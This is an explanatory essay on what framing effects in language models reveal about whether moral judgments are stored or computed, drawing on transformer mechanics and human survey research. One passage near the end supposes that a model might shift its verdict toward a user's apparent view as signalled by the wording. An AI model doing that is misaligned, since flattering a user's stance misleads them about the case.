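# Framing sensitivity as evidence about how a language model computes its judgments

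## How a language model answers a question, and what stored and computed judgments are

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether someone in a story acted wrongly or which of two policies is better. A model's judgment is its verdict, rating or choice on such a question. Judgments often shift when someone rewords a question without changing its facts or options. Such a shift might suggest that the model worked out its verdict on the spot, since a verdict it had merely looked up would presumably be the same under any wording. Whether this inference holds depends on what "looking up" and "working out" can mean inside a network.

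### From a prompt to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how a language model answers a question. The software joins the user's question to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

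A language model answers a question using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the network's settings, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. Training fixes the weights, first on large amounts of web text, then on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between responses, and on problems with checkable answers. Activations are the vectors that the model computes at each layer as it processes a particular prompt. A new prompt produces new activations but leaves the weights unchanged, and the activations are gone when the conversation ends. A stored judgment is a verdict that training has fixed in the weights and that the model looks up when the question arrives, while a computed judgment is one that the model works out from the details of the case as it processes the prompt.

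Inside each layer, every token position has its own vector, and the layer updates it. Most of the machinery works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that carries information from one position to another, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a simplified formula for it:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and aᵢ is the output of attention at position i. The numbers αᵢⱼ add up to one, and they are larger when xᵢ and xⱼ match better. Real models first multiply the vectors by learned weights, and they run many of these operations in parallel in each layer.

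The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In two example sentences from the same chapter, a chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired, or because it was too wide. A person who has read to the end knows that "it" is the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. But the model's vectors at "it" are the same in both sentences, at every layer, because the sentences don't differ until three words later. Only the vectors from "tired" or "wide" onwards can differ.

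In experiments on wording, the position of a change therefore matters as well as its content. A loaded word in the opening sentence can influence every position after it, but a reworded closing question cannot affect how the model processes the story before it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, uses twenty dilemmas, nineteen of which repeat the story text of an earlier study byte for byte, and mostly supplies its own closing questions. When two prompts are identical up to the end of such a story, the model's activations over the story are the same in both, apart from rounding, so any difference between the answers must arise from the question onwards.

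### Probabilities, temperature and repeated runs

The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns these scores, u, into probabilities. The probability of token k is exp(uₖ) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all tokens. Researchers can obtain a moral verdict from a model in several ways, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses three. For one set of dilemmas, the model must pick "A" or "B" in at most three tokens. For another, the experimenters randomly assign letters to "It's good," "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong" and compare the letters' probabilities. For a third, the model gives one of five verdicts along with brief reasoning.

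With two possible answers, A and B, the log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Under softmax, this equals A's logit minus B's. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, two words with logits of 1.2 and 0.9 get probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.3, the difference between the logits. Log-odds are useful because the same shift in logits changes a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. Adding one to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Two rewordings can therefore change the log-odds equally, even if one of the effects looks negligible in percentages.

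Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. In the same example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. The software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a lower temperature makes it pick the most likely token more often, without changing the order of the candidates. This random selection is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 48% of the time, and an experimenter who ran each of two wordings once could easily mistake this for an effect of wording.

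Commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt when they always take the most probable token, although in theory this should remove the variation. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of the variation to server load. The server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in rounding can change which one ranks first. Routines that give the same result at any batch size fix this but run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

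Training now leads models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as Jurafsky and Martin note. The final verdict depends partly on this chain, so a chance choice of word early in it, or an echo of the question's phrasing, can affect the verdict. Experiments that allow only a letter or two of output rule out written reasoning, so they measure a quicker kind of judgment than most users get.

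### Framing and the Asian disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from research on people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak of an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States, and to choose between two programs to combat it. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and the other read descriptions in terms of deaths.

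| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: **72%** | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that no one is: **28%** |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: **22%** | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 do: **78%** |

Both options are the same in the two rows, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. But the certain option's share of the choices fell from 72% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with each further life counting for a little less. Saving 200 people for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone when the reference point is 600 deaths. If people start from no deaths instead, 400 deaths look nearly as bad as 600, so the gamble becomes attractive.

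They used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the choice, which wording controls only in part. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, instead defines framing as the way someone phrases the question, and the framing effect as the measurable change that results while the facts stay fixed. This definition suits models better because researchers can measure a model's answers without first deciding whether it has a conception of anything. Models also allow a cleaner comparison. The two groups of students were different people, whereas an experimenter can give both wordings to the same weights in separate conversations, with no memory carried from one to the other.

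A framing effect can appear in a model's probabilities even when its answers barely change. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording. Counting only choices would show almost no framing effect, but the loss wording raised the gamble's probability by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording instead lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times. The direction of the shift on a famous text may therefore not carry over to a new one.

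### Three things called "cached"

In computing, a cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Writers on language models use "cached" in at least three different senses, and much of the confusion over whether models retrieve or compute their judgments comes from switching between those senses.

Suppose Dana's brother has told her in confidence that he sometimes blacks out. He drives a delivery van, he has not had a blackout for a year, and he will lose his job if his employer finds out. We ask the model, "Should Dana tell the employer?" and it answers "yes".

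The model may have looked up a stored judgment. Training text contains plenty of advice about dangerous secrets, perhaps mostly in favour of telling, and the weights may have come to link questions of this type directly to "yes". The prompt would then serve only to pick out that item. The year without blackouts would not have affected the answer, and neither would five years. The model still ran all its layers, so it computed something in a trivial sense, but the judgment counts as stored because the verdict was in the weights before the model read Dana's case. Wording can still matter, because it helps determine the key, the internal pattern by which the model finds the item.

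The weights may instead hold only general considerations, such as that breaking a confidence is a wrong, that a driver who faints is a danger, and that a long spell without symptoms lowers the risk. None of these is a verdict on Dana. The layers combine them while processing the prompt and produce "yes". With five safe years instead of one, they might produce "no". This is a computed judgment, even though the model retrieved everything that went into it.

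There is some evidence for ingredients of this kind. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to single moral concerns, then measures how much of the direction for a dilemma between two concerns lies within the plane those two span. The average score was 0.118, against 0.044 for pairs of concerns unrelated to the dilemma. The overlap is real but small, so most of what distinguishes a dilemma internally must come from somewhere else. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, use one shared pathway for every good-or-bad judgment in its tests, moral or not. A general pathway for evaluation fits computed judgments better than stored ones, though a model could have both, with stored answers for familiar cases and the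 pathway for the rest.

In the remaining sense of "cached", the model stores a result for a much shorter time. As it processes Dana's story, it may reach something like "she should tell" by the final full stop, before any question has appeared, and leave that result in the activations at that position as a written conclusion. When the closing question comes, attention carries the conclusion forward to where the answer begins. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses "cached" in this sense for a model's confidence in an answer it has just given. Because attention is causal, the position at the end of the story has no access to the later question, so a conclusion written there can depend on how someone tells the story but not on how they phrase the question.

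A written conclusion is both computed and retrieved. The model computed it at the end of the story and retrieved it at the start of the answer, a fraction of a second later, and it may have built it from ingredients that training had put into the weights months before. "Retrieved or computed?" has no single answer for such a judgment until one says when and where. An experiment that catches the model reading "yes" back from an earlier position has shown retrieval within one prompt. It has not shown that "yes" was in the weights. (Engineers also speak of the KV cache, in which the software keeps attention vectors for earlier tokens so that it need not calculate them again. That changes the speed of an answer and has no bearing on where the verdict came from.)

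### Why the difference matters

Kim and colleagues observe that existing evaluations ask a question once, in one fixed phrasing. If the model answers "yes" to Dana's case, people can easily conclude that it puts public safety above keeping a confidence. That conclusion covers cases nobody has tested, and how far it can be trusted depends on how the model produced the "yes". A stored judgment about dangerous secrets may hold steady across many versions of Dana's story and still be little evidence of how the model would weigh a confidence against an unfamiliar harm. A judgment computed from ingredients is better evidence about new cases that involve the same concerns, but the phrasing may have affected the computation along with the facts. The developer who tests a model before release chooses one phrasing, so the test may not show what advice users will get when they phrase the question differently.

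## What a changed or an unchanged answer would imply

Suppose a model is given the same story twice. It answers "yes" when asked whether Dana should warn her brother's employer, and "no" when asked whether she should break her brother's confidence by telling his employer. Both questions are about the same act. The different answers might suggest that the model worked out its verdict, but they don't establish it.

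### The argument from a changed answer

Set out in full, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two wordings have the same content, meaning the same facts, the same options and the same question.
2. The model's judgment differs between the wordings, by more than it differs between repeated runs of one wording.
3. A stored judgment would not change with the wording.
4. So the model computed its judgment.

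The conclusion is slightly too strong. The premises rule out that the model looked up the same stored verdict both times. But it could have looked up a verdict for one wording that is common in its training text and computed a verdict for the other. It follows only that the model computed at least one of the two verdicts. It doesn't follow that the computation was a good one.

The premise that two versions of a question have the same content is harder to satisfy than it looks, because people can interpret the same words differently. Schwarz and Bohner (2001), in *The Construction of Attitudes*, describe answering a survey question as a series of steps in which people interpret the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment, fit it to the available answers, and sometimes edit it to make a better impression. Context can affect every step, but only effects on the judgment itself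 are evidence about whether people hold lasting attitudes or construct them on the spot. In one experiment they describe, people rated politicians on an 11-point scale that started at "don't think highly of him". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, people took that label to mean an absence of good thoughts. When it ran from −5 to +5, they took it to mean the presence of bad ones, and every politician got better ratings.

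Similarly, in Dana's case, the phrase "break her brother's confidence" might lead the model to judge whether telling would wrong her brother instead of whether telling is right on balance. It would then have answered a different question under each framing, and it could have looked up both answers.

The premise about stored judgments assumes that the model finds the same stored item however someone phrases the question. This may be false, because the wording helps determine the key the model uses to look up the item.

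### Why an unchanged answer does not show retrieval

If a model answers "yes" to two versions with the same content, it has not necessarily looked up its judgment, because a computed judgment need not change with the wording. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper gets 408 whether the problem is about 17 rows of 24 chairs or 24 boxes of 17 pens, so the matching answers don't show that this person memorised the product.

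A model could treat Dana's case in the same way. Its early layers might turn either question into the same internal description: a driver who has had blackouts, a year without one, a secret, a job at stake, and the option of telling. Its later layers might then weigh only that description. The differences in wording would already be gone, so the verdict would be the same for both questions even though the model computed it from scratch.

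Schwarz and Bohner raise the same objection about people. On the "file-drawer" model, people look up their attitudes in memory, and similar answers at different times are a sign of a settled attitude. Schwarz and Bohner argue that this inference is circular without independent evidence. People who form the judgment afresh each time will also repeat themselves if similar information comes to mind, or if different information happens to support the same judgment. The speed of an answer doesn't show which process produced it either, since a fast answer may come from memory or from a quick computation. Speed is no help for a model that answers in a single token, because every such answer passes through the same number of layers.

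An unchanged answer is still evidence against lookup with noisy keys and against a computation that phrasing can sway. It fits both exact lookup and a computation that uses only the content. These two respond differently to new facts, such as five safe years instead of one. If developers train models to ignore phrasing, content-only computation becomes more likely, and an unchanged answer becomes even weaker evidence of lookup.

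### Five explanations of a shift

When an answer does change, there are at least five possible reasons.

| Explanation | What happened | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The model's probabilities were the same under both wordings, and the random choice of tokens produced different answers | Two runs of the same wording disagree as often as runs of the two different wordings |
| Changed content | The rewording altered a fact, an option or the question itself | Careful readers notice a difference in meaning, and the shift disappears once it is removed |
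| Answer form | The model's stance stayed the same, but it leans towards "yes", the letter A or one end of a scale | The shift depends on the answer format and cancels out in an average over formats |
| Noisy keys | The wordings matched a stored verdict more or less strongly, or matched different stored verdicts | The shift depends on which familiar texts each wording resembles, and changing the relevant facts does little |
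| Frame-dependent computation | The model weighed the considerations and gave more weight to those that the wording made salient | The answer moves towards the consideration that the wording emphasises, most of all in finely balanced cases, and it also responds to changed facts |

Several of these causes can contribute to a single shift. Noise, changed content and answer form can each produce one whether the underlying verdict was stored or computed, so an experimenter has to account for them before asking whether the verdict was stored.

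Noisy keys and frame-dependent computation are harder to tell apart, because they often predict a shift in the same direction. "Warn" draws attention to the danger on the road, which should push a computed verdict towards telling. But "warn" is also common in advice about dangers, where the usual verdict is to speak up. "Break a confidence" is common in advice about secrets, where the usual verdict may be to keep them. A model that only looked up the verdict for the closest type of text would therefore shift in the same direction as one that weighed the considerations.

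### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the answer shifts with probability 0.8 under frame-dependent computation, 0.6 under noisy keys and 0.1 under exact lookup. The ratio of two of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a shift favours one explanation over another. A shift favours frame-dependent computation over exact lookup by 8 to 1, but over noisy keys by only about 1.3 to 1.

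Now add computation from content alone, also with a 0.1 probability of a shift, and start by treating all four as equally likely.

| Process | Probability of a shift | Belief after a shift | Belief after no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-dependent computation | 0.8 | 50% | 8% |
| Content-only computation | 0.1 | 6% | 38% |
| Noisy keys | 0.6 | 38% | 17% |
| Exact lookup | 0.1 | 6% | 38% |

A changed answer makes exact lookup unlikely, but it only raises the probability that the model computed its judgment from 50% to 56%. An unchanged answer lowers that probability from 50% to 46%. With these numbers, the test provides a good deal of evidence about whether wording matters but very little about whether the verdict was stored in the weights.

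Under exact lookup, a shift can come only from noise or a change in content or answer form, so the 0.1 probability of a shift depends on how well the experimenter has controlled for these. If an unnoticed bias towards "yes" raised it to 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, the ratio of 8 to 1 would fall to 1.6 to 1. Testing more cases does not remove the dependence on estimated probabilities. Ten independent shifts would favour frame-dependent computation over noisy keys by about 18 to 1 if the probabilities of a shift were 0.8 and 0.6, but would favour neither if both were 0.7.

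### Stored and constructed attitudes in people

Social scientists have debated for decades whether people answering survey questions recall existing opinions or make up answers on the spot. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, when 10 would have done so by chance. Converse proposed that some people had perfectly stable opinions and that everyone else answered at random. If this were true of a typical question, the 13 would be 6 people with fixed opinions and 7 of the other 14, who stayed on the same side by chance.

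Converse tested the idea on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On this idea, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Those who hadn't switched would be a mixture of people with real opinions and people who had repeated an answer by chance, and their predicted correlation was 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49, though the predictions fitted other questions less well.

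A rival explanation was that the people who seemed to answer at random cared about the issue but were evenly torn. Converse accepted that, if so, a slight rewording would tip them one way or the other, whereas people with no opinion would keep answering at random. He dismissed this explanation as absurd because it required the question to leave one group certain, the rest perfectly torn and nobody in between. But he only assumed that rewording would have these effects and did not test it.

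A language model allows a cleaner version of this study. Converse had at most a few answers from each person, who might have had a change of mind in between, whereas an experimenter can run a prompt thousands of times on the same weights or read the probabilities directly. But in a model, as in a person, a 50% probability of "yes" may mean either that strong considerations balance or that there is nothing to go on. If a rewording consistently shifts the answer, that suggests there were considerations in balance, although a stored verdict that matches the new wording better would produce the same shift.

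The inconsistencies that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) run in one direction, so random answers cannot explain them. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people one bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Either bet could also lose chips. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic concludes that people construct such preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a "master list".

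A preference reversal alone doesn't prove that people compute their answers when asked, since they might have stored a preference and a price separately. A successful prediction from a theory of how people set prices is better evidence. If people give too much weight to the prize because prize and price are both in dollars, then prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners should produce fewer reversals. With such prizes, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. A framing effect in a language model is likewise stronger evidence of computation when a theory of that computation correctly predicts when the effect will grow or shrink.

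Slovic's results apply only partly to framing. Choosing and pricing are different tasks, and Slovic distinguishes consistency across such tasks from consistency across descriptions of the same options, which is closer to framing. The reversals between choosing and pricing also disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have learned fixed answers or a steadier way of working them out, and we can't tell which from their consistency. A model's training also contains a great deal of repetition and feedback, so its consistent answers could have either explanation.

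The closest human counterpart to frame-dependent computation is the process Zaller and Feldman propose in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They suggest that most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues, and answer by averaging over the reasons that happen to be on their minds. These are more likely to include whatever people have thought about recently, such as earlier questions in the same survey. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first considered whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. One teacher in Zaller and Feldman's own study wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools.

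The theory also explains how people can give stable answers without storing a verdict. In one of its examples, 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue. If the person answers from a single consideration drawn at random, they will give the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time. If they instead follow the majority of five, the figure rises to 89%.

Zaller and Feldman found some support for this when they interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked for their thoughts on each issue. Among people who explained themselves after answering, those whose remarks all favored one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. The few whose remarks were evenly split repeated theirs 50% to 59% of the time. But anyone who changed sides and then justified both answers would automatically have had mixed remarks. Another group gave their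 thoughts before answering, which avoids most of this problem. The gap was smaller in that group, where people with one-sided remarks repeated their answer 73% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for those with evenly split remarks.

In this theory, a person recalls considerations from memory and computes the verdict from them, as in the version of Dana's case where the weights hold only general considerations. But the theory's explanation for unstable answers may not apply to models. People in a hurried interview may think of only one or two considerations, while attention gives a model access to every fact in the prompt. Chance can decide which consideration a model pursues, much as it does with the teacher, but only when the model writes out its reasoning.

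### Whether firm attitudes resist rewording

If stored judgments do not change with wording, rewording a question should sway people with settled convictions less than people who have hardly thought about the issue. Survey researchers long assumed this. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments that tested it in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Random halves of each sample heard different versions of a question. Everyone then said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

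The assumption that people with weaker attitudes are more affected by a change in the question did not hold. They were more affected in 15 of 31 comparisons and less affected in 16. In one experiment, some people were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. More people declined to allow the speeches than chose to forbid them, by 17 percentage points among those who were very certain of their view and about 19 among the rest. An early experiment on abortion had fit the assumption, with a shift of 10 points among the certain and 28 among the uncertain, but the difference did not recur in four further experiments.

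Adding a middle option was the only kind of change that worked as expected. When the survey offered one, such as keeping marijuana penalties as they were, people with weaker attitudes moved to it more often, by about 17 points on average. Krosnick and Schuman treat this as a special case, because people who care less about an issue tend to hold moderate views, so a middle option suits them.

Their question about oil supplies shows how percentages can mislead. People chose between two predictions, that oil would be used up in about 15 years or that there would still be plenty in 25. When people heard "used up" second instead of first, the share who chose it rose from 7.8% to 16.7% among the very certain, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among the less certain. The second increase is about twice as large in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds (0.86 and 0.79).

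Sensitivity to wording did not pick out the people who seemed least likely to have a stored attitude. The implications for stored attitudes depend on what a firm attitude is. The same measures of strength do predict which attitudes last and which resist persuasion, so Krosnick and Schuman continued to trust the measures and concluded that wording affects answers in ways they had not understood. Schwarz and Bohner suggest instead that people who care about an issue have more information readily in mind, so they reach the same judgment each time without storing it.

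Conflict between a person's considerations may matter more than how strongly they hold a view. Zaller and Feldman cite a study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted answers by 19 points on average among people who called an issue very important and also had mixed feelings about it, while other people were not susceptible. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a language model's high-confidence judgments are the stored ones, or that they will change least when the question is reworded.

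Human inconsistency can also enter a model through training, because developers use people's ratings of responses to shape its behaviour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the work of Converse, Slovic and Zaller to these ratings and argue that many of them do not reflect settled preferences. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They propose consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference, but note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would be perfectly consistent while rating the wrong quality. If raters' verdicts depend on how a case is phrased, training could store a different verdict in the weights for each phrasing. The model's answer would then change with the wording even if the model only looked up stored judgments,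 because the raters had constructed theirs.

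## Rewordings that are logically equivalent

A change in a model's answer shows framing sensitivity only if the two wordings have the same content, and the strictest test of that is logical equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false, as with "the cup is a quarter full" and "the cup is three-quarters empty". An experimenter who uses only such pairs doesn't have to rely on readers' impressions that the two versions mean the same thing.

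When a rewording reverses a yes/no question, the experimenter has to convert both answers into a verdict on the same act before comparing them. If Dana can only tell the employer or keep quiet, "yes" to "Should Dana tell?" gives the same verdict as "no" to "Should Dana keep quiet?"

### "Should" and "should not"

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) makes this conversion for 14 dilemmas about medicine, money, war and other subjects. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that may save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked for a business that would be easy to break into. The model reads one of four proposals about robbing the business, then agrees or disagrees. The robbery is the example below, but the percentages are average rates of endorsing the act over all 14 dilemmas.

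| Proposal (shortened) | Answer that counts as endorsing the robbery | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | Agree | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| He should not rob the store | Disagree | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| He should save her even if he must rob the store | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| He should not save her if he must rob the store | Disagree | 61% | 49% | 97% |

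Elkins and Chun ran every proposal 30 times on each model. For each dilemma they subtracted the lowest of the four endorsement rates from the highest. The resulting index is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if the model always endorses the act under one wording and never under another. They collected 39,975 usable decisions from 26 models, then excluded three models that often returned malformed answers. The remaining 23 had a mean index of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.63). The mean was 0.36 for both the US and the Chinese models, and 0.81 for the open-source ones.

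Some of this is noise, because the difference between the highest and lowest of four rates can't be negative, so chance variation doesn't average out to zero. With 30 runs per wording, a model that endorsed the act half the time under every wording would still score about 0.19 on average. But noise can't account for most of the result. A statistical test detected an effect of wording in 61.9% of the combinations of model and dilemma. The effect also persisted in a check at temperature 0, where the mean index was 0.80, compared with 0.67 at the usual temperature of 0.7. That increase was not statistically significant, and it could arise simply because a model that always gives the likelier answer can turn a 60–40 split into 100–0.

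A more serious problem is that the four proposals are less equivalent than the scoring requires. Anyone who agrees that the repairman should rob the store must disagree that he should not, but the reverse doesn't follow. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required would consistently disagree with both, and would be scored as rejecting the robbery under the first wording and endorsing it under the second. The fourth proposal differs even more from the first because it rules out saving the daughter, and many people who oppose the robbery would not agree to that. Elkins and Chun accept that the proposals may differ in what they suggest, for instance that "should not" implies someone has considered the act, but they treat them as logically equivalent.

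The open-source models disagreed with the four proposals 71%, 80%, 54% and 97% of the time, so they rejected each one more often than not. Disagreement rose from 54% to 97% between the third and fourth proposals, which differ in little besides the word "not". Elkins and Chun's conclusion that the models notice "rob the store" and ignore "not" therefore can't be the full explanation. A general lean towards answering "disagree", which concerns only the form of the answer, explains the first two proposals just as well. A model that disagreed with everything would score exactly 1.00, as Olmo 3 7B did.

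Among the commercial models, adding "not" to the plain proposal changed average endorsement by 15 points for the US group and 4 for the Chinese group. Opposite shifts in different dilemmas may have cancelled out in these averages. Even so, the largest departures came from the fourth proposal, which is the least clearly equivalent, and the mean index of 0.52 probably overstates the effect of negation alone.

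Two other findings bear on how the models reached their answers. The required output put the decision before the reasoning, so a model without a separate thinking mode could not use its written reasoning to decide. Switching on such a mode lowered the index for Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23, but other models improved less, and in some dilemmas reasoning made things worse. Wording also had almost no effect in a dilemma about patient confidentiality. Elkins and Chun suggest that training text may contain a clearer consensus on this dilemma, which would make the verdict more stable whether the model computed it or had it stored.

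### What a choice of words gives away

Two logically equivalent wordings may still differ in a way that a sensible listener should care about. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker picked. Many logically equivalent wordings fail this test, because speakers don't pick their words at random.

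Suppose a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some background condition C holds than when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, C is then more probable after the speaker says A than after the speaker says B:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe a dice experiment in which two logically equivalent reports support quite different conclusions. People rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some dice had five white sides and one black, and others had five black sides and one white. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. A listener who initially thought the two kinds of die equally likely could therefore conclude from "black three times out of six" that there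 was about a 70% chance that black was the rare colour. After "white three times out of six", the chance would be about 21%.

Listeners seem to pick up such cues. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, had them pour half the water from one into the other, and asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Wording can also reveal a speaker's attitude. In another experiment, people described either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, both with the same rate of successful projects, and were much more likely to mention the brilliant team's successes. A manager who hears about a team's successes therefore has some reason to think well of it.

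Sher and McKenzie argue that a rational listener can treat A and B differently even if they entail each other. Whatever follows from A also follows from B, but the listener also knows which one the speaker said, and saying A is not equivalent to saying B.

Tversky and Kahneman instead defended the traditional view by claiming that people who respond differently to two equivalent wordings see this as a failing and want to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that Tversky and Kahneman offered only anecdotes as evidence. In two experiments by Frisch, 69% and 47% of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. In McKenzie and colleagues' own work, just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's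 interests to be swayed by whether the doctor mentioned the 80% of patients who are cured or the 20% who remain sick.

It is less clear how much of the human framing effect this inference explains. If people infer things from a speaker's choice of words, the effect should shrink when the speaker had little choice. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people, and the effect shrank only occasionally. It shrank consistently when the speaker was a competitor, whose hints a listener has reason to distrust. So people are sensitive to the speaker's motives, but some of the effect may remain because a word like "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat", which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give as the common explanation.

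The disease problem is a harder case for the theory. When Sher and McKenzie let people choose their own wording for it, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But the standard problem uses the same wording for both options, so the theory would have to explain why a speaker who describes both in terms of lives saved is hinting at the certain one. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this. They give another reason why a shift in choice need not be an error. A person's values may not rank the two options at all, and someone without a ranking can choose differently under each wording without making a mistake.

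These two defences of framing effects have different consequences for language models. A model learns from text by speakers who chose their words for reasons, so it has had ample opportunity to learn what those choices reveal. Someone who asks whether Dana should "break her brother's confidence" probably disapproves of telling. A model might detect this and shift its answer towards the user's apparent view, even if it had simply retrieved a stored verdict on the case. The two questions would then differ in content that matters to the answer, and the shift would not show that the model had weighed anything in Dana's story. If the shift instead came from an unsettled ranking, the two wordings would have the same content, so the shift would still count against exact lookup of one stored verdict.

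Whether a model should respond to the hint depends on what the speaker knows. A doctor who cites a survival rate may know how other treatments compare, but a user who asks about Dana knows only what the prompt contains about the case.

### Success rates and failure rates

An experimenter can avoid the ambiguities of "should" by changing only how a prompt states a probability. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone considers a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal claim. Each scenario came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% probability of a good outcome. The gain wording stated that probability, such as "80% chance of success", and the loss wording stated its complement, "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk of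 the action from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Nearly all the other changes were small shifts towards caution. Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". If "yes" and "no" had been the only options, some of these changes would have been recorded as reversals and others missed, so the flip rate would have depended heavily on how many cases lay near the boundary between the two answers.

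The loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings by 0.285 points on average. Three people rated how risky a sample of the responses made the action sound, without knowing which wording had produced each response. Their ratings showed a similar difference, averaging 3.51 for loss and 3.24 for gain.

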